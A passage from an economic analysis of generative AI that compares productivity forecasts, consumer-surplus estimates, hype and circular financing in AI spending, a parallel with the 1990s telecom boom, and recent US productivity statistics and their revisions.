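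Two well-known forecasts use the second method and differ tenfold. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise TFP by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reasons that if AI works by cutting the cost of individual tasks, its effect on the economy depends on how many tasks it affects and how much it saves on each. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same approach and arrive at 6.8%. Both multiply four numbers:

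TFP gain over ten years = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks where AI pays × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of value added

The inputs in the table come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers try their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
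| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

None of these disagreements is extreme, but they all shift the estimate in the same direction, and the formula multiplies them. Using Acemoglu's figure for exposed tasks with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give a gain of 2.3%.

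Estimates of the share of tasks exposed to AI differ because researchers define exposure differently. One study went through occupations' tasks one by one and found that AI could substantially speed up tasks worth about 20% of GDP. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that looked at the abilities each job requires and put the exposed share at about 60% in the United States.

The 23% comes from a study that estimated how often American firms would save money by using computer vision at the costs of the time. Using that figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper over the decade. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. A fall of 50% a year would raise it to about 80%.

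Acemoglu estimated the savings at 27% by averaging the gains from AI in two experiments, 40% for analysts and 14% for customer-support workers. Aghion and Bunel use a later figure of about 25% for the support workers, whose gains grew with practice. They also add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left out that experiment because its task was too narrow.

Developments since 2024 support the higher inputs. AI has become far cheaper, so 23% now looks too low for work with text and code, and the experiments tested tools that are several generations old. The revenue figures also support the higher inputs. If American spending is 0.4% of GDP, a v of about 2.7 would mean that AI has already delivered all of the gain Acemoglu forecast for a decade. Aghion and Bunel's gain would require a v of 18 at today's spending, or spending of about 2.7% of GDP at a v of 3.5.

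*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's forecast with one from Anthropic's Economic Index, which puts the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. The whole difference comes from the saving per task, since the other inputs are nearly identical. Better measurement of how much time AI saves on real work would therefore do more to resolve the disagreement than another study of which tasks are exposed to AI.

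*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the formula leaves out too much because Acemoglu sets aside, without good reason, AI's ability to improve work that machines already do and to create new tasks for people. Aghion and Bunel note that their own estimate excludes any help that AI gives to research. They also tried a method that needs no list of tasks. If AI matched the computer boom in the United States, it would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe, it would add 1.3. But they worry that a few dominant technology companies could keep out competitors and limit the gains.

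Hulten's theorem is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when gains are large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, computes exact results for three scenarios. In the most extreme, by 2030 AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60% of the work in those tasks, and unit costs there fall by more than half. Multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, close to the exact result of 13.4%. GDP rises much more, by 32%, because AI makes capital more profitable and firms install more of it. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and in the mildest one TFP rises by only 0.7%.

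### Value that revenue leaves out

Competition can cut revenue without reducing value. Suppose AI does a task that is worth $10 to a customer, and the only seller charges $5. If a rival forces the price down to $1, revenue from the same number of tasks falls by 80%, and v, the value per dollar of revenue, rises from 2 to 10. Customers could therefore gain a great deal in a year when revenue is flat.

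Consumers get most of their AI free, so researchers have to ask them what it is worth. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much compensation people would need. Someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so the answers measure consumer surplus, the value beyond the price.

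The average user would need $124.50 a month to give up generative AI. Across 115 million users, that is a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The main AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

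Most users value AI at well below the average. The median user would give up AI for a month for about $11, and in a small December 2024 survey the median was 52 cents. *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post, points out that using the median would cut the total from $172 billion to $16 billion. After several corrections, it estimates a total of about $25 billion.

Multiplying the median by the number of users is the wrong way to find the total value, though. If nine people value a product at $10 and a tenth values it at $1,000, it is worth $1,090 to the group, not $100. But the blog post is right that the total depends on a small group of enthusiasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500 to give up AI. They count each of these people as valuing it at $500, which accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. Some of them may need AI that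 much. Others may have refused because the question was hypothetical or because they disliked being asked to give something up.

About half of the respondents also use AI for work. When a freelancer values a chatbot because it saves billable hours, the benefit is partly a productivity gain, so adding the survey's total to an estimate of business gains would count that part twice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. Taken literally, this gives a v of about 13 for consumers. But the revenue figure is a July 2025 forecast and is probably too low for 2026, when OpenAI's subscriptions alone may have brought in about $12 billion a year. Only a quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription, so a large part of the surplus goes to people who pay nothing. It would be a mistake to apply a ratio like this to business spending.

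The paper also cites William Nordhaus's finding that innovators captured about 3% of the social value of major technologies in the late twentieth century. Nordhaus measured the extra profits that innovators earned, while revenue also covers chips, electricity and staff. Dividing AI revenue by 3%, which would give a value of more than $6 trillion a year, therefore misuses his result.

### When one buyer's gain is another's loss

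Revenue can also exceed what society gains. Two pizzerias that share 1,000 orders a week in the same town might each pay $500 a week for AI that writes and targets their advertisements, because either one would lose orders worth more than $500 if it stopped while its rival continued. Total orders stay at 1,000. The willingness-to-pay argument holds for each owner, since both are well informed, spend their own money and renew every week. But together they are $1,000 a week worse off than if neither had bought the AI.

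Lawsuits can work in the same way. If two companies are fighting over $10 million, each may pay for AI research to match the other's, but the $10 million only changes hands. Job applicants who send out hundreds of AI-written letters and employers who buy AI to filter them are also using AI to keep up with each other.

Let z be the share of spending that only moves gains from one party to another. The formula becomes

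net gain = s × ((1 − z) × v − 1)

With s at 0.4%, v at 3.5 and z at 20%, the gain falls from 1% of GDP to about 0.7%. If half of all spending were of this kind, the gain would be 0.3%.

Nobody knows z. Firms in the Census Bureau's data use AI most often for sales and marketing, where this kind of rivalry is common. But some advertising tells people about products they would want, and better legal research can lead to fairer rulings. Most of the known revenue from coding agents pays for software, which usually does something useful, although some of that software places advertisements. AI also affects people who don't buy it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention digital addiction, changes in expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery, but their estimate doesn't include them.

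Sceptics also object that video games earn a great deal of money without automating anyone's work. The games industry's worldwide revenue is roughly as large as generative AI's was in August. They are right that revenue alone is not evidence of automation. Their objection applies well to someone who pays $20 a month to chat with an AI companion, because that person's enjoyment has real value but has nothing to do with productivity.

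The comparison with games applies less well to businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. A firm that spends millions of dollars on tokens expects to cut costs or sell more, and either would be an economic effect that games don't have on their players. Even so, a firm might buy AI to improve its product or outdo a competitor without replacing any labour.

Direct evidence of automation would have to come from firms' spending on staff. PIMCO calculates that if AI's only benefit were savings on labour, spending $1.2 trillion a year on it would make sense only if labour's share of national income fell by 4 percentage points. By the same reasoning, today's spending of around 0.4% of GDP would require a fall of only about 0.4 points. Labour's share can move that much in a year for other reasons, so savings from replacing labour could already cover all of today's AI spending without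 being clearly visible in national income figures.

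## How far hype could explain the spending

In a boom, revenue can be a poor guide to value. Firms may buy AI as an experiment, or because the chief executive ordered it. Start-ups may pay for it with investors' cash, sellers may sell it below cost, and suppliers may fund their own customers.

These problems affect both customer payments and capital investment, which people often confuse. In August 2026 customers were paying close to $200 billion a year for generative AI, which is evidence of current demand. The largest cloud companies are on course for about $770 billion of capital investment in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This investment is evidence of what investors expect customers to buy later. Hype could explain a good deal of it even if every customer's payment were justified.

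### Trial budgets and orders from management

A firm that pays for a trial thinks AI is worth testing, which is a much weaker judgement than thinking it is worth the price. If most trials fail, the spending stops when they end. Spending can last longer when managers order staff to use AI, sometimes with targets for token use, because those staff have little reason to report that it doesn't help.

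Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of usage costs.

But trials are usually small, and much of the spending is now large. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers that bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. They spend about $2.2 million each on average, which is a lot for a trial. The previous year's customers are now spending about nine times as much as they did then, whereas they would be spending less if most of their trials had failed. Some customers may well have cut back after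 the June backlash, because Anthropic's revenue grew far more slowly in the following quarter than in the one before, but it still grew by 47%.

Large companies' spending is also weaker evidence of AI's value than it looks. AI from Anthropic makes up less than 0.1% of the expenses of its Fortune 500 customers, and a company can waste that much for years before its board asks about it. A small software firm whose AI bill rivals its payroll has to know whether the money is well spent, so its decision to renew is stronger evidence that AI is worth paying for.

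### Start-ups that pay with investors' money

Suppose a start-up charges $80 a month for a coding assistant and pays a model developer $100 for the tokens each subscriber uses. The developer books $100 in revenue, $80 from a customer who wanted the product and $20 from the start-up's investors. When the investors stop funding the loss, the start-up has to raise its price or limit use, and the developer loses at least the $20.

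Anthropic was exposed to this in 2025, when two customers, possibly Cursor and GitHub Copilot, each supplied 12% of its revenue. Cursor relied partly on investors' money, while GitHub's owner, Microsoft, has ample money of its own. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) assesses the risk of a bubble separately for each layer of the industry and puts AI application firms with thin profits among the segments that look most like a bubble.

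The exposure has since shrunk, with the five largest customers supplying 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For a deliberately harsh estimate, we can assume that investors paid for everything those five bought, deduct another 6% for customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules, and write off a third of the remainder, an arbitrary fraction, as trial spending. This leaves a little over $8 billion, six times Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 before any deductions. Smaller start-ups outside the top five also spend investors' money, so the true figure could be lower, but it is hard to explain most of the growth this way.

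A start-up in trouble may also switch suppliers before it stops buying. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. The switch reduced Anthropic's revenue but barely changed demand for AI.

### Prices below cost

If a service costs $10 to provide and sells for $5, customers will buy it for jobs worth $6. Each of them gains a dollar, but every job uses up $4 more than it is worth. The earlier formula for the net gain from AI, s × (v − 1), assumed that a dollar of revenue uses up a dollar of resources. If it uses up c dollars, the formula becomes

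net gain = s × (v − c)

For Anthropic, c is now close to 1. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with those of Sacra and Tully. The first-quarter results are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Computing and infrastructure ($bn) | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss ($bn) |
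|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $0.72 | −1.67 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $0.48 | +0.97 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $0.58 | −0.57 |

Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that computing cost Anthropic $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025. The third-quarter operating loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its third-quarter net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of this was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The debt recorded on Anthropic's books grew as the shares became more valuable.

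The computing bill covers both running models for customers and developing new ones. A company that loses money on every answer it sells has to raise prices or hope that its costs fall, while one that earns money on answers and spends it on research could, in principle, cut the research. Epoch AI used press reports to split Anthropic's 2025 costs into about $2.7 billion for running models and $4.1 billion for training them. Revenue was about $4.5 billion, which covered the cost of running models with $1.8 billion left over, but not the cost of training as well.

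Published margins for Anthropic range from the 40% behind that estimate to the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The table can be used instead of these margins. Even if all computing spending in the third quarter had gone to serving customers and none to research, it would have come to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Adding the cloud marketplaces' cut, assumed for illustration to be 20% of half of sales, brings that to 68 cents. On average, Anthropic sells its service for well above the computing cost of providing it.

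Some individual customers probably still pay less than it costs to serve them. If a subscriber on a $200 plan uses tokens with a list price of $1,000, and serving them costs 30 cents per dollar of list price, Anthropic loses $100 on that person. But subscriptions bring in only 21% of its revenue, and light users offset at least some of the losses on heavy users.

Sceptics reasonably reply that a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. Companies move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as each new release changes which model is best, as Sacra notes. On this view, the cost of training the next model should be counted against revenue from the current one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its whole computing bill, including the training of newer models, by about $7 billion, which is more than it spent on training in all of 2025. The 2025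 models seem to have paid for themselves, but only because revenue grew so fast. If growth stops while each new model still costs several times as much as the last, revenue will no longer cover the cost of training.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, and c was about 2.6. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Its booked revenue for the year should be around $35 billion, judging by the first three quarters and a run rate of about $50 billion in the fourth. Computing alone would then cost about $1.40 per dollar of revenue.

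It is less clear whether OpenAI's revenue covers the cost of running its models, because its computing bill includes research and around 95% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Free use can inflate revenue only indirectly, by attracting subscribers who would not have come if everyone had to pay from the start. For the American industry as a whole, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* concludes that revenue amply covers running costs but not development.

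The earlier estimates of price elasticity, 1.08 to 1.57, give a rough idea of how much demand would shrink if prices had to cover all costs. If the elasticity is 1.4 and prices double, usage falls by 62% and revenue by 24%. Across the full range of estimates, doubling prices reduces revenue by between 5% and 33%. Subsidies could therefore inflate token totals much more than revenue. However, the estimates come from price cuts, and customers who have built AI into their work may react differently to a price rise.

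### Future commitments

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. According to Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Another $378 billion or so falls due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year.

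Anthropic can pay the first year's bill, because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. Paying for the later years depends on future sales. Tully looked at seven computing contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, so a fall in demand would cut revenue within weeks but leave most of the costs in place for years.

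### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon in April 2026 is one example. According to inter.capital, Amazon had already invested $8 billion, and it promised up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

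| Step | What happens | Whose revenue rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon buys $5 billion of new Anthropic shares | Nobody's, since Amazon has swapped cash for shares |
| 2 | Anthropic pays Amazon for computing | Amazon's |
| 3 | Amazon buys chips, buildings and power | Amazon's suppliers' |
| 4 | Businesses pay Anthropic for Claude, some of them through Amazon's platform | Anthropic's, and Amazon's through its cut |
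| 5 | Anthropic's shares become more valuable | Nobody's, though Amazon can record a gain that adds to its profit |

The investment can inflate Amazon's revenue in step 2 and its suppliers' revenue in step 3, but not Anthropic's, which depends on whether anyone pays in step 4. Critics who cite circular deals as a reason to distrust Anthropic's sales figures are therefore questioning the wrong company's revenue. The exception would be an investor that also buys AI from the company it invested in. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft also uses Claude in its own products. Even in this case, most of the money for those products comes from Microsoft's customers.

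In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, Baker (2026) argues more carefully that much of the money Anthropic spends with Amazon and Alphabet comes from those two companies, directly or because their backing reassured other investors. That fairly described the first nine months of 2025, when Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and took in $2.5 billion. In the same months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, after paying for computing.

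Anthropic's bank balance supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so by June 2026 it had used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money. Investors' money could matter more for the $100 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon, because Amazon's investment of up to $33 billion could cover as much as a third of it.

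Circular money matters more for OpenAI, which can't pay its bills from sales. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* ("What are AI circular deals?"), traces $10 billion that the Japanese investment group SoftBank borrowed through bonds in September 2026 and sent to OpenAI on 1 October. OpenAI spends such money on chips from Nvidia and on data-centre rent, which it pays to an energy company affiliated with SoftBank. This spending raises the revenue of both companies. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, and in August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations for a site in Ohio where it will be the only chip supplier. If OpenAI ran short of cash, Nvidia would lose a large customer and also have to pay the obligations it had guaranteed.

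Headline figures exaggerate these deals. When Smith (2025) wrote *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, people were talking about Nvidia investing as much as $100 billion in OpenAI. Francis points out in *Is there an AI bubble?* that by July 2026 the press was reporting $600 billion of financing between the two companies, but in August they signed the $105 billion guarantee. A guarantee also costs the guarantor nothing unless the customer fails to pay.

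The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has tried to count circular deals systematically, and Lee reports its results for 1,246 AI companies. Between 2021 and 2025, these companies received 55.2% of their investment from other AI companies. Of that money, 46.4% went between a supplier and its customer. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies was potentially circular. Deals between a supplier and its customer made up only 16.1% of the number of investments between AI companies, so they tend to be larger than the rest. The BIS has also warned that companies often disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026).

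Nvidia is the company with the most to gain from funding its customers. Its stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion to $93.9 billion between January and July 2026, while it earned about $178 billion in revenue. If the whole increase had been cash, and the recipients had spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, it would account for a third of those sales, which is a rough upper limit. The true share must be well below that because part of the increase came from rising share prices, though loans and guarantees would add something. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so even if all of OpenAI's deals collapsed, something else would have to explain most chip demand.

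### Data centres as a bet

Suppose the $770 billion invested in 2026 has to earn a 10% annual return and wears out in five years. It must then bring in about $203 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff, roughly as much as the entire generative AI industry's revenue in August. That covers only one year's investment, and Epoch AI projects that more than $1 trillion will follow in 2027. The calculation overstates the AI revenue needed, because buildings outlast chips and much of the equipment runs search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Even so, today's customers cannot justify the current construction, and investors are counting on many more.

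According to Francis's summary of Bain's 2026 estimate, sustaining the construction would take an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while existing uses might reach $1.2–1.8 trillion.

Companies can make such a bet without being confident that it will pay. A cloud company loses money if it builds too much but may lose customers for good if it builds too little, so each has reason to match its rivals. For years they paid for this construction from profits. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lee cites a Morgan Stanley count of about $450 billion in AI-related bonds by early September, twice the total for all of 2025. When companies borrow to invest, disappointing returns can hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

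### The internet boom of the late 1990s

Executives at the telecom company WorldCom helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Telecom companies cited figures like this to justify laying enormous amounts of optical fibre.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They estimated traffic from the networks' capacity and typical load, because no public body had measured the total since the government's backbone closed in 1995. They found that traffic was doubling about once a year. The table compares their estimates, and Odlyzko's later updates, with the traffic the claim would have implied from the end of 1996.

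| End of year | Estimated US traffic (terabytes a month) | If it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 5.9 billion |

Traffic did grow about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, but people kept quoting the figure for years after the spurt ended. By the end of 2000, it overstated traffic by a factor of more than a thousand.

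Equipment makers helped pay for the construction. Lucent, the largest in the United States, agreed in 1998 to lend the start-up carrier Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's own equipment and services. Lucent booked the sales, and its revenue looked healthy as long as Winstar could keep borrowing. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, partly because it had spun off some businesses. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Most of the new fibre lay unused.

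Investors had trusted usage figures from companies with something to sell, though nobody outside those companies could check them. Token totals have the same weakness. Revenue is harder to inflate because auditors examine it, although WorldCom's audited accounts were false by about $11 billion.

But internet traffic grew about fourfold between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, while the companies that carried it were failing, so anyone who concluded from the crash that the internet had been a fad made a worse mistake. The surplus fibre made bandwidth cheap, and later internet businesses relied on it. Morningstar similarly argues that an AI bubble can ruin investors and still leave behind a technology that raises productivity. Wang and Chen likewise describe AI as a real technological revolution with bubbles in some segments.

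Customers seem to be using the AI capacity that exists, since Anthropic was paying a steep premium for computing at short notice in 2026. In 2001, by contrast, much of the fibre laid in the 1990s was unused. But a glut of AI chips would leave much less behind for the next generation of businesses than the fibre did, because chips are out of date within a few years and fibre lasts for decades.

### Telling hype from value

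Spending that comes from hype should behave differently over time from spending that comes from value.

| Observation | Expected from hype | Expected from value | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Customers leave when trials end | Customers stay | Strong for Anthropic, unpublished for OpenAI |
| Spending per customer | Rises during trials, then falls | Keeps rising | Rising fast, with some firms cutting back |
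| Response to price rises | Customers leave | Most customers pay | Little direct evidence |
| Growth after investor money tightens | Revenue falls with funding | Revenue holds up | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% is the best evidence on renewals, but it is a poor measure of how many customers leave because it is weighted by dollars. The figure would be the same if half of a year's customers had left and the other half were spending 18 times as much. The published figures don't include the number of customers who left.

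Customers' contracted future purchases from Anthropic also rose 28% during the third quarter, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion. A firm that doubted AI's value would be slow to sign such a contract. Still, Anthropic offers discounts for these commitments, and the commitments grew more slowly than its revenue.

Prices have mostly been falling, so nobody has seen how customers would respond to a general rise. The closest evidence is what they buy when cheaper models are available. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as its Sonnet 5.5, and almost all of OpenAI's revenue on OpenRouter comes from models more expensive than its cheapest. Many buyers evidently think better answers are worth paying for. But some firms have cut back because of their bills, so there is a limit to what customers will spend even without a price rise.

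Investor money may have begun to tighten in November 2026. Stock markets had their worst week since March 2020 in the week to 20 November, with AI and chip companies leading the fall, according to *Meet Your Overlords* (Spencer and Roach, 2026). Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to drop sharply now that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who championed its support for customers, has left. Yet Anthropic went public that week, and OpenAI's revenue had already gone flat in October, so neither company's figures can yet be read as a response to scarcer money. Start-ups usually hold a year or more of cash, so if their investors do pull back, the effect on their token spending would probably not show until well into 2027.

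## What productivity statistics show and why they can lag

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated 3.6%. If the figures for earlier quarters don't change, the revision raises year-over-year growth from 2.1% to about 2.4%. That is strong by recent standards, but US productivity grew as fast in many years before generative AI existed.

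The quarterly rates are annualized, so output per hour rose by about 1.2% in those three months. GDP grew at a 4.3% annual rate while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. AI or a burst of demand that firms met without hiring could produce that combination.

### Labour productivity and TFP

Yearly figures are steadier. The table is based on BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which covers private business outside farming.

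| Period | Labour productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the weak years before the pandemic, and about the same as in the 1990s. It slowed in 2025, mostly because growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by almost half.

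BLS splits labour productivity growth into three parts. In 2025, more capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8. Capital's contribution fell from 1.1 points in 2024 despite the data-centre boom, and total capital input grew by 2.7% in both years. But the 2025 estimate is preliminary and uses six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so it could miss some of the surge in AI chips.

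These figures conflict, at least for 2024, with Mihov's claim that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, because BLS found that TFP was the largest contributor in 2024. His claim fits better with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's TFP index, which is adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The adjustment is needed because a factory that adds a night shift gets more from the same equipment without any new technology. The adjusted index has grown only modestly since 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

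### Revisions

Anyone who had drawn conclusions from the first estimate of each recent quarter would often have been wrong.

| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The figures for late 2025 come from BLS and Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4*. Those for the latest quarters come from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) and Reuters. The newest estimate of productivity growth differs from the first by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between growth in 2007–2019 and growth since.

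Productivity estimates change when statisticians revise either output or hours worked. When they raised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, the productivity estimate had to rise too. In early 2026, BLS lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. That raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, and the revision accounts for more than a quarter of the increase over the 2007–2019 rate.

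The revised count of workers may be too low. In *Q1 2026*, an analysis for The Productivity Institute, Fleming (2026) explains that many firms include unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they report to BLS but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that BLS later uses to correct its figures. If the number of workers left out grew during 2024 and 2025, which he thinks is possible, the official figures understate growth in hours and overstate growth in productivity. Omitting a constant number of workers would bias the level of productivity but hardly affect its growth.

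### How long a change in trend takes to detect

Even perfectly measured quarters would vary a lot. The latest estimates for the five quarters above have a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of about 2 percentage points. Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number. For a rise in the trend to stand out by two standard errors, a common threshold, the number of quarters needed is roughly

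n = (2 × σ ÷ δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of quarterly growth and δ is the rise in the trend, both in percentage points.

| Rise in trend growth (points a year) | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | half a year |

The formula is a rough guide. It treats the old trend as known and each quarter as independent. In practice, a strong quarter is often followed by a weak one, which makes averages settle sooner, but recessions and recoveries can distort growth for years. Even after the stated time, the measured rise has only about an even chance of clearing the threshold.

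The first row matches the contribution of about 0.3 points that surveys of time saved implied for the year to mid-2026. National statistics could not confirm or rule out an effect that small soon enough to be useful. The last row is closer to the early stages of transformative AI, and an effect that large would be visible within a year. The ordinary figures of 2025 and 2026 are therefore strong evidence that nothing on the scale of the last row has begun, but they are almost no help in judging whether AI is adding a few tenths of a point.

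Economists at the San Francisco Fed use a more careful method. They assume that the economy moves between long periods of high and low productivity growth and estimate the probability that it is in a high one. At the end of 2025, that probability was about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. Both estimates leave a lot of uncertainty. They also predate the strong third quarter of 2026 and the two unremarkable quarters before it.

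They then tested how their model would have done in the 1990s. It identifies the computer boom easily with data up to 2025. When the data ended in 1997, both probabilities were rising but neither showed for certain that a boom had started, although labour productivity had begun to accelerate in mid-1996. Forecasters in 1997 had a harder job than the model, because the test used revised data that nobody had then. Labour productivity is ahead of TFP today, much as it was in the late 1990s, and the economists treat this resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism. One earlier boom is weak evidence for that, because a pickup that faded could have begun the same way.

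### The dispute over the recent pickup

In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI was already raising productivity. The government had just lowered its count of jobs created in 2025, while GDP seemed to be growing well. From this he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He thought firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

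His estimate relied partly on a forecast of fourth-quarter GDP that proved too high. Trading Economics reports that BLS cut its estimate of output growth for that quarter from 2.6% to 1.5%. Productivity grew 2.2% over the whole year, more slowly than in 2024. That is still well above the 1.5% rate of 2007–2019, but the slowdown from 2024 doesn't fit well with the claim that the payoff began in 2025.

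Carollo and colleagues trace the pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which limits how much it could have contributed. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the transition is yet to come. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so they could not consider the strong third quarter.

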